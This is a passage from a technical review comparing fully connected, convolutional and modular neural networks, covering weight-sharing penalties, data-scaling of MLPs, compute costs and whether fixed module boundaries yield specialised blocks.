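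$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{kb + |d(g)| + \log(2n/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of distinct weight values, $b$ is the number of bits that store each value, $n$ is the largest number of weights allowed, $m$ is the number of training examples, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. The term $|d(g)|$ is the length of the description that assigns each weight its value.

Tying weights lowers $k$, but the description of the network must then include the ties. For a convolution, this adds little because one rule covers all positions. If the ties follow no pattern, the description needs an entry for every nonzero weight, which can cancel much of the reduction. Neyshabur concludes that pushing weights towards similar values should not help unless the ties have a simple structure.

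### A penalty on unequal weights

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues (2024), in *Weight-Sharing Regularization*, tried it anyway. They penalise the difference between every pair of the $d$ weights in a layer:

$$\mathcal{R}(w) = \frac{1}{d-1}\sum_{i>j} |w_i - w_j|$$

Plain gradient steps do not make weights exactly equal, just as they do not make weights exactly zero under an L1 penalty. The researchers therefore compute the penalty's effect exactly by treating the weights as sticky particles on a line. The smallest weight moves up, the largest moves down, and the others move at speeds that depend on their rank. When two weights meet, they stick together and continue at their average speed.

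Suppose the weights are 0, 0.1 and 1, and the penalty is strong enough to move the outer two by 0.2. The middle weight doesn't move at first. The lowest weight rises by 0.1 to meet it, and the two then rise together at half the speed for the remaining time, ending tied at 0.15. The highest weight falls to 0.8.

Shakerinava and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with Neyshabur's set-up for 400 epochs:

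| Network | Accuracy | Weights at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 81.85% | 99.99% |
| Fully connected | 69.20% | 0% |
| With β-LASSO | 71.37% | 95.33% |
| With their own L1 method | 73.66% | 99.58% |
| With the weight-sharing penalty | 73.50% | 0% |
| With both | 73.75% | 99.71% |

(The convolutional figure counts the connections that the design leaves out as zeros.)

The sharing penalty closed about a third of the gap to the convolutional network, but the L1 method, which isn't designed to tie weights, did equally well. The differences among the last three networks are too small to interpret, since the paper gives no error bars. A convolution needs weights that are both sparse and shared, and no network in the table learned both. The sharing penalty alone left no weights at zero. Combining the penalties left hardly any sharing, probably because the L1 penalty pulled the tied weights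 to zero.

The paper's measure of weight sharing is also hard to use. The printed formula divides the number of distinct nonzero values by the number of nonzero weights, so a convolutional network should score close to zero, yet its score in the table is 99.61%. The table probably gives one minus the formula. But even the ordinary fully connected network scores 91.05%, perhaps because many of its weights round to the same stored number, so a high score is weak evidence that a network has learned anything like a convolution. The pictures are more convincing because they show similar local filters at different positions, though the researchers selected some of these examples.

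β-LASSO did much worse here than in Neyshabur's experiments, at 71.37% instead of 85.19%. Neyshabur trained ten times as long, and the ordinary fully connected network was also weaker in the later study than in Neyshabur's after the same 400 epochs (69.20% against 72.77%). The rerun doesn't refute the original figure, but it suggests that the improvement depends on long training or careful tuning.

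### Data whose order is unknown

The advantage of a convolution depends on the designer's assumptions about the data being correct, including that nearby pixels are related. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way makes no difference to a fully connected network, but a convolutional network then applies its filters to patches of pixels that mostly weren't neighbors in the original image.

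Shakerinava and colleagues tested this using 60% of the MNIST training images, shifting the digits by random amounts and wrapping them around at the edges. In one variant, they shuffled the pixels before shifting, which separated neighbouring pixels but still produced shifted copies of the shuffled image. In the other, they shuffled the pixels after shifting, which destroyed both properties.

| Network | Normal pixels | Shuffled before shifting | Shuffled after shifting |
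|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98.82% | 97.98% | 71.32% |
| Fully connected | 92.40% | 92.40% | 92.40% |
| Fully connected, L1 penalty | 93.57% | 93.57% | 93.57% |
| Fully connected, weight-sharing penalty | 95.04% | 95.04% | 95.04% |

The convolutional network lost less than a point when only the neighbourhoods were destroyed, but more than 27 points when the shifts also stopped being meaningful. Weight sharing therefore mattered much more than locality in this task, the reverse of what Neyshabur found on CIFAR-10. The digits could appear anywhere, whereas the objects in CIFAR-10 are usually near the centre. The value of each part of a fixed design depends on the data, so a designer who doesn't know the data may fix the wrong part.

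Neyshabur suggests using β-LASSO in fields such as computational biology, where people know little about the data's structure. Learning the connections is a real advantage there, but the 85.19% overstates it. Neyshabur trained on augmented images, which Shakerinava and colleagues describe as cropped and slightly rotated. Cropping or rotating an image requires knowing where its pixels belong. The result is independent of pixel order only if one augments the images before shuffling their pixels, and someone with data of unknown structure can't augment it this way.

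Lin and colleagues' fully connected network reached about 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without using the order of the pixels. It reached 78% when they added deformed copies of the images, but they say that with the copies, the method is no longer independent of pixel order. The 70% is therefore the better guide to how well a fully connected network could do on an unfamiliar kind of data, although a newer method might improve on it. Local connections can form without deformed copies, as Pellegrini and Biroli found.

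### Replacing structure with data

In *Scaling MLPs*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) asked whether enough data can make up for the missing structure. Their fully connected networks (MLPs) had modern additions, such as connections that skip layers, but were not pruned and had nothing specific to images.

Without extra data, the fully connected networks were much less accurate than ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network. The best one reached 75.4% on CIFAR-10 and 31.7% on ImageNet, while ResNet-18 reached 93.2% and 69.7%. The best fully connected network was also less accurate on CIFAR-10 than Neyshabur's pruned network, although the two studies used different data augmentation.

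Bachmann and colleagues then trained larger networks on about 12 million images from ImageNet-21k, a collection with roughly 11,000 classes, and fine-tuned them on each smaller dataset:

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 blocks, no augmentation | 69.9% | 43.0% | 15.2% |
| 6 blocks | 91.5% | 76.4% | 38.7% |
| 12 blocks | 94.2% | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| 12 blocks, average over 100 crops | 95.5% | 82.6% | 51.5% |

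As of 2023, a plain fully connected network could match a convolutional one on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 if it was first trained on millions of other photographs and the convolutional one was not. On ImageNet it was still well behind, even though its score rises to 57.9% under newer labels that count any object in the image as correct.

The last row shows the effect of averaging the network's predictions over 100 random crops of each image. This raised accuracy on ImageNet by about eight points but took about 100 times as much computation per prediction. Bachmann and colleagues take the gain as a sign that the network still has trouble locating the object. A convolutional network has less need for the crops because it applies the same detectors everywhere in the image.

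Augmentation also supplied some of the missing structure. A network trained on 12 million images without augmentation scored 69.9% on CIFAR-10, while one trained only on CIFAR-10 with augmentation scored 75.4%. Shifted copies of an image train a network to treat position as often irrelevant, a property built into convolutions. Bachmann and colleagues found that augmentation also made the learned features more local.

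They also estimated how best to divide a growing computing budget $C$ between the number of weights $P$ and the number of training examples $N$:

$$P \propto C^{0.35}, \qquad N \propto C^{0.65}$$

With 100 times as much computation, the best fully connected network has about 5 times as many weights and sees 20 times as many examples. Earlier work found that for transformers, both should grow about tenfold. A network with less built-in structure needs to devote a larger share of its added computation to data, so it would be least suitable where examples are scarce. This weakens the case for using such networks to discover structure in unfamiliar fields, where large datasets may not exist.

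### The computation that unused connections take

Neyshabur's β-LASSO network started with 256 million weights, about 177 times the 1.45 million of the deep convolutional network. Its implementation saved neither memory nor computation as the weights became zero. Gao and colleagues had the same problem with sparse language models.

The ratio of weights overstates the difference in computation, because a convolutional network uses each weight at many positions. Its locally connected version does the same arithmetic but uses each weight once per image, so its 3.42 million weights approximate the number of multiplications in both. The fully connected network needs about 75 times as many multiplications per image. It also trained for 4,000 epochs, while the deep convolutional network reached 88.84% accuracy after 400. In total, training the fully connected network took roughly 750 times as much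 arithmetic, and it was less accurate.

In Neyshabur's designs, the number of weights in the fully connected version grows with the fourth power of the image's width, compared with the square for the other two versions. Going from 32 by 32 pixels to the more usual 224 by 224 would multiply the fully connected version's weights by 7⁴, or 2,401, giving the deep design about 600 billion.

A fully connected network can run faster than these counts suggest, because graphics processors handle large dense matrices efficiently. Bachmann and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single processor with 24 gigabytes of memory. Their largest network, with 124 million weights, took about 450 seconds per pass through ImageNet-21k, so 800 passes would take about 100 hours. But they kept the images at 64 by 64 pixels, partly to limit the size of the first layer.

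### Modules with boundaries drawn beforehand

A designer can also fix a network's modules before training, so nobody has to find them afterwards. Each module may or may not then learn a distinct function.

In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) tested this on data generated by a known number of rules, so that an ideal network would use one module for each rule. They compared three kinds of modular network. In the first, the researchers sent each example to the correct module. The second learned the assignment, but the researchers specified which information to base it on. The third learned everything from the task, as modular networks usually do.

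Assigning examples to the correct modules helped, especially when there were many rules, but the third kind of network gained little of this benefit. Its modules often collapsed, meaning that it relied on some and left others little used, and the problem grew with the number of rules. The second kind collapsed less, though its modules still specialised imperfectly. Assigning examples at random avoided collapse completely but gave poor specialisation, so using the modules evenly does not show that they do different things.

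Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, left the choice of job to training and fixed only the boundaries. They divided the units of each layer into equal blocks, usually four, and rewarded the network for keeping its weights inside them. Their measure, clusterability, is the share of the squared weights that connect units in the same block:

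$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j \text{ in the same block}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}$$

If two blocks of one unit each have weights of 1 within each block and 0.5 between the blocks, $C$ is 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8. If all four weights are equal, $C$ is 0.5. An ordinary image classifier scored about 0.6 with two blocks, even when Golechha and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to choose the blocks.

Starting from blocks that the algorithm had found gave an advantage that disappeared during training, so the boundaries were drawn arbitrarily instead. A small transformer that learned modular addition reached a clusterability of almost 1 and still solved its task completely. In GPT-2 Small, most layers could become considerably more modular before performance suffered.

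Golechha and colleagues tested for specialisation by running a CIFAR-10 classifier with only one block switched on, or with only one switched off. One block was enough to recognise trucks, and without it the network mostly failed to recognise them. The same was true of another block for deer. In GPT-2 Small, most predictions needed only one or two of the four blocks after modular training, whereas a large fraction needed three or four after ordinary training. They also report smaller circuits for individual classes in the CIFAR-10 network.

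The claim that fixed boundaries make units specialise, which these examples seemed to support, did not last. A later version of the paper is titled *Studying Cross-Cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) report in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* that Golechha and colleagues now find that the blocks do not reliably specialise more than those of ordinary networks.

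### An independent test of fixed blocks

Rossigneux and Haroun repeated the method on 100 classes from ImageNet. Their network has a few convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers of 512 units, and they divided the second of these into four blocks. They used mutual information to measure how much the most active block reveals about an image's class. Mutual information is zero if every class activates the blocks equally often. It reaches its maximum, the natural logarithm of 4 (about 1.39), if images of the same class always activate the same block most and the classes are divided evenly among the blocks.

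They also tested their own method, in which only the most active block for each image passes on its output, and the outputs of the others are set to zero. Two terms added to the loss encourage one block to be clearly the most active for each image and the blocks to be used evenly over many images. Neither term uses the class labels.

| Training method | Accuracy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
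| Ordinary | 58.77% | 0.036 |
| Weights kept inside blocks | 57.67% | 0.049 |
| Competing blocks | 57.84% | 0.649 |

Keeping the weights inside fixed blocks lowered accuracy by about a point and hardly changed what the blocks responded to. Competition lowered accuracy by a similar amount but changed what the blocks responded to much more. Part of that change came from letting blocks gain or lose units during training. In a separate comparison, mutual information was 0.409 with strictly fixed blocks and 0.638 with adjustable ones.

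The ablations tell a different story. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the block that its images activated most often, then removed one block at a time. They compared the loss of accuracy on the block's own classes with the loss on all others:

| Training method | Layer | Loss on own classes | Loss on other classes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Second | 32.22 | 21.64 | 10.58 |
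| Weights kept inside blocks | Second | 37.40 | 15.50 | 21.90 |
| Competing blocks | Second | 22.38 | 11.39 | 10.99 |
| Ordinary | Third | 19.90 | 13.13 | 6.77 |
| Weights kept inside blocks | Third | 24.48 | 10.59 | 13.89 |
| Competing blocks | Third | 27.32 | 9.17 | 18.15 |

Even in an ordinary network, an arbitrary block mattered more to some classes than to others, so the truck and deer examples of Golechha and colleagues are hard to judge without the same test on a network that had no modular training. In the second layer, competition did not increase this difference compared with ordinary training, but keeping weights inside blocks doubled it.

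Rossigneux and Haroun discount that last result because the classes were unevenly divided, with fewer than three blocks in effective use in the second layer and fewer than two in the third. The objection is fair, but it doesn't explain why their own method looks so much better on one measure than on the other. The two measures may capture different things. Mutual information depends on what activates a block, while ablation depends on what the network uses the block for. Lange and colleagues had already found that these often disagree.

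According to Rossigneux and Haroun, Béna and Goodman's work suggests that specialisation may depend on the network's architecture and how limited its resources are, as well as how separate its modules are. This fits the competition experiment, in which only one block was available for each image.

### Knowing where a function will be

A convolutional design guarantees some properties of a network before training begins. The invariant convolutional network of Shakerinava and colleagues gave the same answer for every test image wherever the digit appeared. With the ordinary fully connected network, at least one shift of the digit changed the answer for 44.5% of the images. The weight-sharing penalty reduced this to 31.6%, so even the best learned version was not fully invariant.

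Fixed modules give a weaker kind of knowledge, because the reader knows where the boundaries are but not what each module will learn. Rossigneux and Haroun found that competing blocks grouped related classes, such as dogs or vehicles, about three times as often as chance would. To see whether the grouping was stable, they trained separate networks with four and eight blocks. Of the pairs of classes that shared a block in the four-block network, 28% also shared one in the eight-block network, compared with 14% by chance. If each of the four blocks had split evenly into two, the figure would have been about 48%. Someone who had studied one network could therefore make better guesses than chance about the other, but would still have to check them.

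A designer who fixes the module boundaries in advance must also choose which layer to divide, and a poor choice may lower accuracy. In single runs, competition in the first fully connected layer lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, while competition in the third raised it by 0.3. Rossigneux and Haroun think that features in the early layer are still too general to divide among modules.

A designer who wants to know in advance what a module will do has to assign its function as well as its boundary. Gradient routing does this by letting chosen training examples update only chosen parts of the network. The designer can then remove an ability by removing the part that learned it. But someone has to name the ability and identify the relevant examples before training, so the method can't reveal a function that nobody expected. Golechha et al. and Rossigneux and Haroun both contrast gradient routing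 with their own methods.
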